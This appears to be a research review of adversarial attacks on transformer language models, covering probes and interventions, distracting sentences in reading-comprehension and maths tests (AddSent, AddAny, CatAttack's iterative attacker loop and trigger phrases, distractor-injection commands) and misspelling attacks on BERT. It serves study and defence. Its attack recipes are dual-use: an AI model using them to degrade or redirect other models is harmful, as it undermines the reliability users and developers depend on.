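# Adversarial attacks on transformer language models and what they show about learned representations

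## How a transformer represents text, and what counts as an attack on it

An adversarial attack on a language model is a deliberate change to a text, or to the numbers the model computes from it, that makes the model fail where a competent reader would not or produce output its developers trained it to withhold. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace adversarial attacks, which predate these models, to the mid-2000s, when researchers showed that slight changes to spam could get it past the filters of the time. The attacks drew wide attention from 2014, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make the best image classifiers mislabel a picture.

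Attacks matter for security and also serve as experiments. When a model answers a question correctly but fails on a version that any reader would find equally easy, the failure is evidence about what the model relied on for the first answer. Interpreting that evidence requires some knowledge of how a model turns text into numbers.

### From text to vectors

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Before a transformer processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. Frequent words usually have their own token, and the tokeniser splits rarer words into several tokens. Google's BERT model (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a list of 30,000 tokens. Typing errors can matter partly because a single swapped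 letter can replace a common token with a string of fragments that rarely occurred together in training.

The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training. In the smaller version of BERT, this vector has 768 entries. The model adds a second vector to it that marks the token's position, because the rest of the architecture does not register word order. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so "bank" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

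A stack of layers, twelve of them in the smaller BERT, then revises these vectors. The vector at a given position after a given layer is the token's representation at that layer, also called a hidden state or activation. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network (MLP), and each part adds its output to what is already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified and without a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

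h′ = h + Attn(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The representation at any layer is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It is convenient for experiments because researchers can add or subtract a vector at any point and see how the output changes.

Attention carries information from one position to another. For every position i, the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It scores each position j as qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the key vector, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output at position i is the weighted sum of the values. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel with different matrices; the original transformer had eight per layer. In "the bank raised its lending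 rates", a head can bring information from "lending" to the position of "bank", so that "bank" is represented differently than it would be in a sentence about a river. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately.

*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews evidence that attention weights do not reliably show what a model relied on. In the best-known experiments, which used mainly recurrent networks rather than transformers, researchers constructed quite different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Later methods that follow attention through all the layers of a transformer agree better with its predictions than the raw weights do, but Barez and colleagues still warn that attention alone cannot establish what information a model uses.

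### Encoders and text-generating models

BERT is an encoder in which every position can attend to all the others, before and after it. For its main training task, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in each text, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and trained the model to predict the originals from the context on both sides. To turn BERT into a classifier, a developer adds a weight matrix W that maps c, the final vector of a special token at the front of every input, to label probabilities softmax(Wc). Further training on labelled examples (fine-tuning) then adjusts the whole network. The classifier uses only this one vector, so BERT can hold information about the sentence that the classifier can't use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the vector as a poor bottleneck because it discards information held in other tokens and intermediate layers.

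Text-generating models, such as the GPT series, restrict attention to earlier positions. They learn to predict the next token and write by appending one prediction after another. An attack that adds a sentence to the end of BERT's input can alter the representation of every earlier token, but in a text-generating model the added sentence leaves those representations unchanged and acts only through later tokens that attend to it.

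The training task also affects what information each layer holds. Mondal and Jagtap report a comparison in which models trained to predict the next token gradually lost information about the current token across layers as they formed a prediction of the next one, whereas models trained to fill in blanked-out words first lost part of the token's identity and then rebuilt it near the top layer. A claim that a model "represents" something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

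### Defining an adversarial example

Let f be a model and x an input that it handles correctly. An adversarial example is an altered input x′ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x), but x′ is similar enough to x that the correct answer is still clear to a person. Similarity is easy to define for images. An image is a grid of numbers, so the attacker can require that no pixel change by more than ε, an amount too small for a viewer to notice.

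Text has no equivalent of the small pixel changes used to attack images, partly because tokens are discrete. An attacker working on an image computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error, and moves every pixel slightly in that direction. The gradient can also be computed for a text's embeddings, but an embedding moved this way generally matches no token, so no text would produce it. The attacker has to replace whole tokens instead, and the number of possible combinations is large. A twenty-word sentence with ten possible substitutes for each word has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

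Preserving meaning is harder. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) observes that changing even one word of a paragraph can drastically alter its meaning. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an attack on an English-German translation system that replaced "100F" with "102F" in a sentence about the heat. The system then produced a translation that mentioned 22C. This output is plainly wrong, but the replacement also changed the meaning of the source sentence, so the example would not count as an attack under a strict similarity condition.

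Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore replace the single condition with a list. An attack has a goal function G, which is true when the model has failed in the intended way, and constraints C₁ to Cₙ, all of which the altered text must satisfy. The constraints may concern meaning, grammar, character overlap with the original, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which constraints apply depends on the situation. A student trying to deceive a plagiarism checker needs grammatical prose, while someone who wants a chat model to answer a request it would normally refuse may not care how odd the input looks. The second case also has no correct label, so the goal function checks whether the model complied, and the altered text must still make the same request.

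How vulnerable a model appears depends largely on the constraints placed on the attack. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack produces the intended failure. TextFooler is an attack that swaps words for synonyms. When Morris and colleagues tightened its constraints until human judges were more willing to accept the altered text, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

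### The main families of attack

The attacks differ most usefully in where the change enters the computation.

| Where the change enters | What the attacker does | Illustration | Access usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Misspells words or swaps in lookalike symbols | "fantastic" becomes "f4ntastic" | Outputs only, or gradients |
| Words | Replaces words with near-synonyms | "movie" becomes "film" | Outputs only, or gradients |
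| Added sentences | Inserts text that is irrelevant to the answer | A second date, for a different building, in a passage about when a library opened | Outputs only, or none |
| Universal token sequences | Finds one fixed phrase that causes errors on many inputs | The same few tokens in front of every review | Gradients during the search, none afterwards |
| Optimised suffixes | Tunes a string of tokens to follow a particular request | A string of apparent gibberish after a request the model would refuse | Gradients, or many queries |
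| Embeddings and hidden layers | Adds a vector to the model's internal numbers | No corresponding text | Full access |

The altered input looks less and less like human writing further down the table. The last family is no threat to a model that outsiders can reach only through a chat window, but it is the most direct experiment because it changes a representation without using text.

Two other kinds of attack fall outside this classification. Data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from. Prompt injection hides commands in a document or web page that the model processes, exploiting the model's tendency to follow instructions.

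An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, and black-box if the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. The access a black-box attack needs varies. One of Jia and Liang's attacks required the probabilities that the model gave to its possible answers, another required only the answers, and a third required no contact with the model. An attack transfers if it was built on one model and also succeeds against another. Transfer lets an attacker prepare an input on a model with public weights and use it on a closed one. It also gives evidence about why models fail, because a failure that several separately trained models share is unlikely to be an accident of one set of weights.

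### Oversensitivity and overstability

Jia and Liang distinguished two opposite failures. A model is oversensitive if its answer changes when the meaning has not. For example, a classifier might label "The plot gripped me from start to finish" as praise and "The plot gripped me from beginning to end" as a complaint. A model is overstable if it misses a difference in meaning because the wording is similar. For example, it might correctly answer that the bicycle came from Ana when given "Ana lent Omar a bicycle", but give the same answer for "Ana borrowed a bicycle from Omar".

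Both failures persist in large text-generating models. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) changed only the names of the people or the format of the numbers in 677 school mathematics problems. Three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave different answers on 28.8% to 45.1% of the problems. Average accuracy can conceal this instability. *perturber* (2026) tested edits that a user could make by accident. One type, confusing similar words, flipped around fifty answers on each model but left every net score almost unchanged, because some correct answers became wrong while some wrong answers became correct by luck.

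*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six then-frontier models for overstability on programming tasks. Replacing "characters" with "phonemes" in a task ought to change the program, but the models still produced the usual solution. Even with 90% of the prompt deleted, their code passed the original tests in 85% of cases. Recall of familiar exercises would explain that figure at least as well as skill at guessing the missing text. Training that reduces one of the two weaknesses can also worsen the other, because a model that learns to ignore rewording may learn to ignore edits that matter.

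### What a probe can show

When an attack exposes a failure in a model's behaviour, researchers use probes to find out whether the model contained the relevant knowledge at the time. A researcher runs the trained model on many texts, stores the representations h at one layer, and labels each with a property of interest, such as the word's part of speech. The researcher then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from h, leaving the model unchanged. The simplest probe is linear, softmax(Wh + b). If the probe predicts well on new texts, the property is decodable from that layer.

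*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, explains why the implications of a probe's success are less clear than they seem. The probe is itself trained, so it may have learned the task without much help from the representation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for whether a probe is memorising its answers. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might have label 7 in every sentence. Because the labels have no linguistic content, a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%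 and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity also changed which of the model's layers ranked higher. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

These experiments used ELMo, a recurrent network, but the method has since been used on transformers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. To rule out that explanation, the paper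 used controls with labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 probes still beat their controls.

Control tasks assume that the representation cannot help a probe predict random labels, so any success must come from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this assumption. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but a separate test had indicated the opposite. Belinkov adds that giving each word a random label works for studying properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend this to whole sentences.

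A probe may also score well by detecting something correlated with a concept instead of the concept itself. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) describes a constructed case in which the representation did not contain the concept at all. The probe's accuracy was about 50%, or chance, when the concept was unrelated to the model's main task, but it rose as the experimenters made the two more correlated in the data. A low score does not prove that a concept is absent either, since the representation may contain it in a form too complicated for that probe.

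### Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even a sound probe shows only that information can be read out of a representation, and the model's later layers may not use that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which should then be confirmed by further tests, such as intervening on the representation.

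One intervention removes the information. If w is the direction that a linear probe has learned for a two-way property, the experimenter replaces each representation h with

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the component of h along w and keeps the rest. In practice a new probe can often find the property again in what remains, so researchers repeat the step until it cannot. If the model's performance then drops, it was depending on something they removed. Another method, activation patching, copies part of a representation from a run on one text into a run on another and checks whether the output shifts accordingly. A third, steering, adds a multiple of a chosen direction and checks whether behaviour changes in the predicted way.

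Belinkov contrasts two early studies with different results. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to correct the hidden states of a recurrent language model. The model then did better on sentences that tested agreement, which suggests that the probe had found something the model used. Yanai Elazar and colleagues deleted properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and found that removing a property could do little harm to the model's performance even when the property was easy to decode. The studies differ in model, property and method, so they do not contradict each other. Together they show that a model does not necessarily use a property just because a probe can decode it.

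Interventions can also mislead. If a model stores the same information twice, deleting one copy changes nothing, so the information wrongly appears unused. Deletion can also damage neighbouring information and lower performance for that reason instead. Barez and colleagues note that steering directions are often unreliable outside the data used to find them, and that a successful one may work through pathways that have little to do with the concept it is supposed to represent.

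### Decodable, used and robust

Saying that a model "knows" something can mean at least three things. The knowledge is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the representations, *used* if the model's behaviour depends on it, and *robust* if it survives changes of wording. Testing the first requires a probe with proper controls, testing the second requires an intervention, and testing the third requires repeating the same measurement on reworded or attacked text.

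High accuracy on ordinary text does not establish the third claim, as *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows with simple arithmetic. For a set of restaurant reviews, let T be 1 if the service was good and 0 if it was bad, and let N record the same for the food. A probe whose score is T + 0.5N separates good service from bad perfectly, because every review with good service scores at least 1 and every other review scores at most 0.5. Yet rewriting only the sentence about the food, from good to bad, lowers the score by 0.5, half as much as making the same change to the service.

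Klein found the same pattern in real probes on Qwen2.5-7B. Klein chose training reviews in which the opinions of service and food agreed 90% of the time. In probes statistically as accurate as the best one, reversing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the two classes. These figures come from fewer than ninety pairs of reviews, but gender had smaller effects of the same kind on a probe for occupation. Most of the systematic effect disappeared when the training data no longer linked the two attributes, so the problem came largely from the probes' training rather than from the model. The same caution applies to probes meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true.

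The three claims allow more than one explanation for a successful attack. Suppose a model answers correctly on the original text and wrongly on the altered one. If a probe trained on ordinary text can still detect the relevant property in the model's representation of the altered text, the model probably had the knowledge but did not use it in later computation. If that probe fails but a new one trained on altered texts succeeds, the model encodes the property in a form that varies with the wording. If every reasonable probe fails on both altered and ordinary text, the model most likely never had the knowledge and used some other cue to answer the original correctly.

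## Distracting sentences in reading comprehension and mathematics

One of the simplest attacks on a language model adds a sentence that has no bearing on the answer and leaves the original text unchanged. Jia and Liang built the best-known attack of this kind for SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. According to one paragraph, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. The tested system answered correctly. Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

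The added sentence shares many words with the question but concerns a different person, number and game. A system that chooses it is overstable.

SQuAD scores answers by F1, which measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Let v be this score, f the model, and A an attack that alters a paragraph p, question q and answer a. Jia and Liang measured

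Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

where the sum runs over the test set D. Most of the procedure exists to ensure that the original answer stays correct.

### How AddSent and AddAny build a distractor

Their main attack, AddSent, has four steps:

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with nearby words in a space of word vectors. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
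2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, using a fixed list of 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About fifty handwritten rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the grammar. Three others then reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

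AddSent tests the model with every surviving sentence, up to five per question, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks one of the sentences at random, so it doesn't need to query the model.

AddAny does not require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and changes them one position at a time. For each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, then keeps whichever gives the lowest expected F1 over the model's probabilities for its possible answers. The search makes up to six passes through the ten positions, adding four new starting sequences if the first three passes fail. It stops once the model's most probable answer shares no words with the correct one. The results are gibberish full of words from the question. Another variant, AddCommon, can use only common words.

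### Results for systems and for people

AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published systems from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang ran AddAny, which can take thousands of queries per question, on four systems, and their average F1 fell from 75.7 to 6.7. AddCommon, which does not deliberately include words from the question, lowered the average for the same four to 46.1, so repeating question words makes the attack much stronger but is not essential.

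Fifteen of the sixteen systems were neural networks with pre-transformer designs, counting single models and ensembles separately, and the other was a logistic regression. In their 2026 review, Mondal and Jagtap mistakenly describe all sixteen as transformer-based and use the result as evidence about transformer representations. The evidence about transformers comes from later experiments.

Jia and Liang also gave the altered paragraphs to crowdworkers, taking the majority answer of three people for each. Human F1 fell from 92.6 on the original questions to 79.5 on AddSent. This drop probably overstates how much the added sentences misled people, because AddSent counts the worst result from up to five versions of a question, and people make occasional mistakes whatever the text. If a group of three had a 5% chance of error on each version, it would err at least once in five versions about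 23% of the time, even if the added sentences had no effect.

AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because each question gets only one attempt. People scored 89.2 on that test, a fall of 3.4 points. The scores that Jia and Liang list for the sixteen systems average 46.6, a fall of almost 29 points. The four main systems took 96.6% of their wrong answers from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people.

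Of the questions that one ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of the questions it got wrong. Systems were also more likely to answer short questions correctly, because changing one word makes the distractor less similar to a short question than to a long one. Both patterns are consistent with a system that looks for the passage most similar to the question.

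AddSent's attacks transferred between systems better than AddAny's. Gibberish that AddAny had tuned against one system lowered that system's F1 score to 7.6, but a system of another design still scored 57.1. The corresponding scores for AddSent were 27.3 and 40.3. The systems therefore largely shared a weakness to sentences resembling the question, whereas AddAny's strings depended more on the details of one set of weights.

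### BERT and its successors on the same test

Transformers did better on these questions but remained vulnerable. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), BERT-Large's accuracy was 82.5% on the original questions, 64.6% on AddOneSent, and 55.9% when AddSent chose sentences to mislead it. RoBERTa-Large, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, scored 85.8%, 70.3% and 61.5%.

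Other papers report F1 scores, which can be compared with those of the earlier systems and of people. *QAInfomax* (2019) and *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) tested the smaller BERT model, and the 2020 paper also tested RoBERTa-Large.

| | AddOneSent (F1) | AddSent (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen earlier systems, average | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| BERT-Base | 63.4 to 64.8 | 51.0 to 54.0 |
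| RoBERTa-Large | 79.3 | 72.3 |
| People | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The paper labels the RoBERTa figures as exact-match scores and gives lower numbers for F1. These labels must be swapped, because an answer that matches exactly also has a perfect F1, so F1 can't be the lower score. With the labels corrected, RoBERTa-Large scored about ten points below people on AddOneSent without any training on distractors.

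### Retraining on the attack

An obvious remedy is to train on attacked examples. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on the SQuAD training set and retrained one system, BiDAF, on both the original and altered examples. They then tested it on a modified attack that used different fake answers (Charles Babbage in place of Jeff Dean, for instance) and put the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end.

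| Test | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after training with AddSent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSent with new fake answers and position | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining removed most of the damage from AddSent but little from the modified attack. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few fake answers it had seen in training. These habits work only because of how AddSent builds its examples, so the retrained system still relied on a dataset artefact, though a different one.

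*Power in Numbers* (2024) found the same problem in ELECTRA, a transformer encoder similar to BERT. After training with one distractor at the end of each paragraph, ELECTRA scored 84.2 F1 on that arrangement. It scored below 35 with two or more distractors at the end, and never above 26 with distractors at the beginning, which was worse than a model trained without distractors. Training with four or five distractors per paragraph worked much better, giving scores above 75 with distractors at the end and above 70 in most tests with distractors at the beginning. With that many distractors, a model can no longer find the answer just by skipping one fixed position.

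In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained a 110-million-parameter ELECTRA model to 89.89% exact match on AddSent, within a point of its 90.73% on ordinary SQuAD. Part of the training taught it to tell apart the names of people, places and other entities. A transformer can therefore learn to do almost as well on AddSent as on ordinary questions. Given the earlier results from retraining BiDAF and ELECTRA, only a test with new fake answers and new positions for the distracting sentences could show whether the model had learned to compare meanings.

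### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues applied the same idea to text-generating models by inserting irrelevant clauses into school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, according to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026). They concluded that the models match patterns and do not really reason. The drop alone does not establish this. Almost every number in a school problem is needed for the solution, so a model might do the arithmetic soundly but treat an irrelevant number as necessary.

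CatAttack applies this kind of distraction to reasoning models, which write out long working before answering. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for phrases that would cause errors on any mathematics problem. Searching directly on a reasoning model would have been slow and expensive, so they used three other models. An attacker, GPT-4o, added text before or after a problem, and a cheaper proxy, DeepSeek V3, tried to solve the altered problem. A judge compared the proxy's answer with the correct one, and the attacker used the result to revise its attempt, for up to 20 rounds.

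They began with 2,000 problems and discarded 382 that the proxy already got wrong. The loop found a successful attack on 574 (35%) of the remaining 1,618. About 114 of these attacks (20%) also produced wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, the target reasoning model.

When the researchers checked the transferred attacks by hand, only 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 valid attacks from 1,618 problems, or about 3%.

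From the successful attacks they took three phrases that could follow any problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They tested the triggers on 225 new problems. R1 normally answered 1.5% incorrectly, and its combined error rate with the triggers was 4.5%. The abstract describes this as an increase of more than 300%, but tripling is a 200% increase. The rise is three percentage points, or about seven of the 225 problems.

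The combined figure has the same flaw as the human score on AddSent. A problem counts as failed if any of the three triggers produces an error, but the baseline is the error rate for one attempt. Three attempts at an unaltered problem, each with an independent 1.5% chance of error, would include at least one error about 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³), which accounts for almost all of the reported effect.

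A model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so its errors are not independent. The results for single triggers confirm this. The savings advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, the cat fact by 1.0 and the suggested answer by 2.0. If errors under the three triggers were independent, the combined rate would be about 7% instead of 4.5%. The fair baseline for three attempts is therefore between 1.5% and 4.4%. Rajeev and colleagues ran each unaltered problem ten times to get their baseline, so they could have calculated how often at least one of three ordinary runs failed.

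The single-trigger results are better evidence. The cat fact had no measurable effect on R1, and it raised the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs by a factor of only 1.24. These results do not support the popular account in The Decoder's *cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, which reported that phrases like the one about cats tripled error rates.

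The most effective trigger on R1 suggested an answer, "around 175", so it was not irrelevant text. In one published example, R1 ran into contradictions while finding the side of a triangle and settled on 175 because the problem had suggested it. The correct answer was 61. Deferring to a false hint is a different failure from being distracted by an irrelevant fact about cats.

The triggers come after the problem, so they don't change R1's representations of the problem itself. Any error they cause must arise later, when the model uses those representations to write its solution.

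### Studies that control the distractors

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) systematically varied the amount of irrelevant material, whereas CatAttack searched for phrases that happened to work. Its benchmark, GSM-DC, builds each problem from a graph whose nodes are quantities, such as the number of supermarkets on a campus, and whose edges each relate two quantities. One path through the graph leads to the answer. A program adds quantities off that path, converts everything to sentences and shuffles them. Because the correct path is known, another program can check each step of a model's working.

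On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen lowered the share of fully correct solutions from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. A solution with even one faulty step counted as incorrect, and the accuracy of final answers fell less. Each condition had 100 problems.

Yang and colleagues also found that distractors did more harm in problems with more steps. They describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rose from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step problems. The trend is more credible than the formula, because a δ of 0.49 implies nearly four times as many errors with fifteen distractors as with one, but Grok's error rate on five-step problems rose only from 57% to 81%.

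The type of distractor also matters. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, tested three types in Bangla mathematics problems. If a girl has 18 mangoes and gives away 10, a distractor could mention her cousin's mangoes, give the weight of each mango, or describe a purchase that she planned but never made. Quantities belonging to someone else caused the most errors. These distractors resemble those in AddSent, which make a similar statement about a different entity.

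Standard models lost up to 41 points of accuracy in these tests, while two reasoning models lost between 14 and 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. The larger reasoning model, Qwen 3 8B, fell from 88.0% to 70.5% on one of the two problem sets. Writing out more reasoning steps reduced the loss of accuracy but did not prevent it, at least in models of this size.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to larger models and eleven datasets in *Lost in the Noise*. They gave each model the task alone, then with a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a "hard negative" (a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it). Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 87.7% to 81.3% with a random document and to 83.2% with a hard negative. On a test that requires combining facts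 from several documents, hard negatives lowered Gemini's score from 84.0% to 33.0%.

DeepSeek R1 showed nearly the opposite pattern. With hard negatives, its score fell from 76.0% to 41.4% on the AIME but only from 70.0% to 63.3% on the document test. How much a model is distracted on one task therefore does not predict how much it will be distracted on another.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from an 8-billion-parameter model and depends on the choice of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest score. The model scored 0.8% on one of the eleven datasets, which pulled its average down to 6.3%. With the arithmetic mean, the drops are smaller but still large. This model's drop is about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop with hard negatives is 29% instead of 38%.

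Scores drop much further when the added text contains instructions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, inserted an unrelated puzzle and a command to work on it. DeepSeek R1 fell from 89.2% to below 1% on a test of general knowledge, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%. Simple commands without a puzzle also took R1 below 1%, so the difficulty of the puzzle cannot explain the drop. The experiment mainly measures which instructions a model follows, so a model could fail it and still be able to recognise irrelevant facts.

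The closed models in these studies have since been superseded, so the size of their losses is a poor guide to current systems. In a related test of some newer open models, *Reasoning Shift* (2026) examined the working that Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen3-32B produced when unrelated text accompanied a mathematics problem. The extra text generally shortened the working, but a manual reading found no sign that the models had misunderstood the task. In the examples from Qwen3-32B, the working included a brief remark that the extra text was irrelevant, then continued with the problem.

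Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that models wrote longer working and became less accurate as distractors grew more similar to the question. The difference in material may explain the different results, since a passage that resembles the question takes more effort to rule out. In either case, a model's written remark that some text is irrelevant does not prove that the text had no effect on the computation.

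### Does attention to the distractor cause the error?

Lee and colleagues looked for a cause in the attention weights of one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They added superficially related distracting text to simple arithmetic questions. One question mentioned a cat and a dog, then gave a probability that the animals had certain weights. The model gave much more attention to the distracting text when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

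This correlation does not show that the attention caused the errors. Harder problems may lead to both more errors and more rereading of the whole text. A model may also return to the distractor after its reasoning has gone wrong. Attention to a distractor can be useful, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may have to process a sentence to reject it. Attention weights are also an unreliable guide to what information a model used. Researchers can settle the question only by changing the attention and observing whether the answer changes.

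*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports interventions of this kind on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its running example is the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful." in front of it lowered the logit of "Berlin" (the model's score for that token before scores are converted to probabilities) by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, though neither sentence suggests another capital.

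The researchers first checked whether the distractor had damaged the model's information about the subject. At the position of a word such as "Germany", the feed-forward parts of the network add information associated with that subject. The researchers measured how strongly these additions favoured the subject's own attributes over another subject's. An irrelevant sentence left this measure effectively unchanged, so the model still had the associated knowledge even though the correct answer had lost support.

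They then intervened on the attention heads in the middle layers. Blocking these heads from attending from the final position, where the model predicts the answer, to the distractor raised the correct token's logit by at most 0.17. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from a run without the distractor recovered 41% to 90% of the loss. These results suggest that most of the interference at this stage does not come from direct attention to the distractor. The distractor was at the start of the prompt, so it could already have influenced the vectors that these heads received. The replacement was not a usable defence, because it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit when the added sentence was helpful.

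Kukreja and colleagues had better results with a narrower intervention. They scored every head by how much it attended to the distractor while contributing less than usual to the correct answer. They excluded heads that retrieve helpful information, then blocked about ten of the highest-scoring remaining heads from attending to the added text. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks and largely preserved the benefit of helpful context. Because the intervention changed attention directly, the result is causal evidence that attention to the distractor in at least some heads reduces accuracy.

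The distractor did harm mainly by weakening support for the right answer, and less by promoting a wrong one. A head's attention weights sum to one, so any weight on the distractor reduces the weight on other tokens. In these heads, the question's contributions became weaker when the distractor was present, which accounted for most of the lost support for the correct token. For these simple factual prompts, the model contained the relevant knowledge but made less use of it. The experiments did not cover reasoning models or distractors that closely imitate the question, as AddSent's do. A model that chooses Jeff Dean may be failing at an earlier point, because it never represents the difference between the two sentences in a form it can use.

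## Misspellings and synonym swaps against BERT classifiers

Misspellings and synonym swaps test for oversensitivity because they alter the words of the original text, which distracting sentences leave intact. Most of the classic experiments use these attacks on versions of BERT fine-tuned to classify texts, for example to label a film review as positive or negative.

### How one typo changes the input

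A misspelling changes BERT's input more than it changes the visible text. If the tokeniser has a single token for "beautiful", BERT starts with one embedding, learned from the word's many occurrences in training. "Beuatiful" has no single token, so the tokeniser splits it into fragments, perhaps "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful". BERT then starts with four embeddings, none of them the embedding of "beautiful". Every later word also shifts three positions and so gets a different position vector. The layers above have to recover the word's meaning from the fragments and their context.

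Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, measured how much misspellings impair the classification of film reviews. They allowed four edits: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. They kept the first and last letters of each word and left words of fewer than four letters unchanged, because psychological studies had found that people can still read words altered in this way. For each review, they tried the permitted edits until one changed the classifier's answer or none remained.

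A single edit lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two edits lowered it to 24.6%. Accuracy can fall below the roughly 50% expected from guessing because the attacker picks the most harmful edit for each review, which does more damage than a random typo would. People still recognized the sentiment of 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

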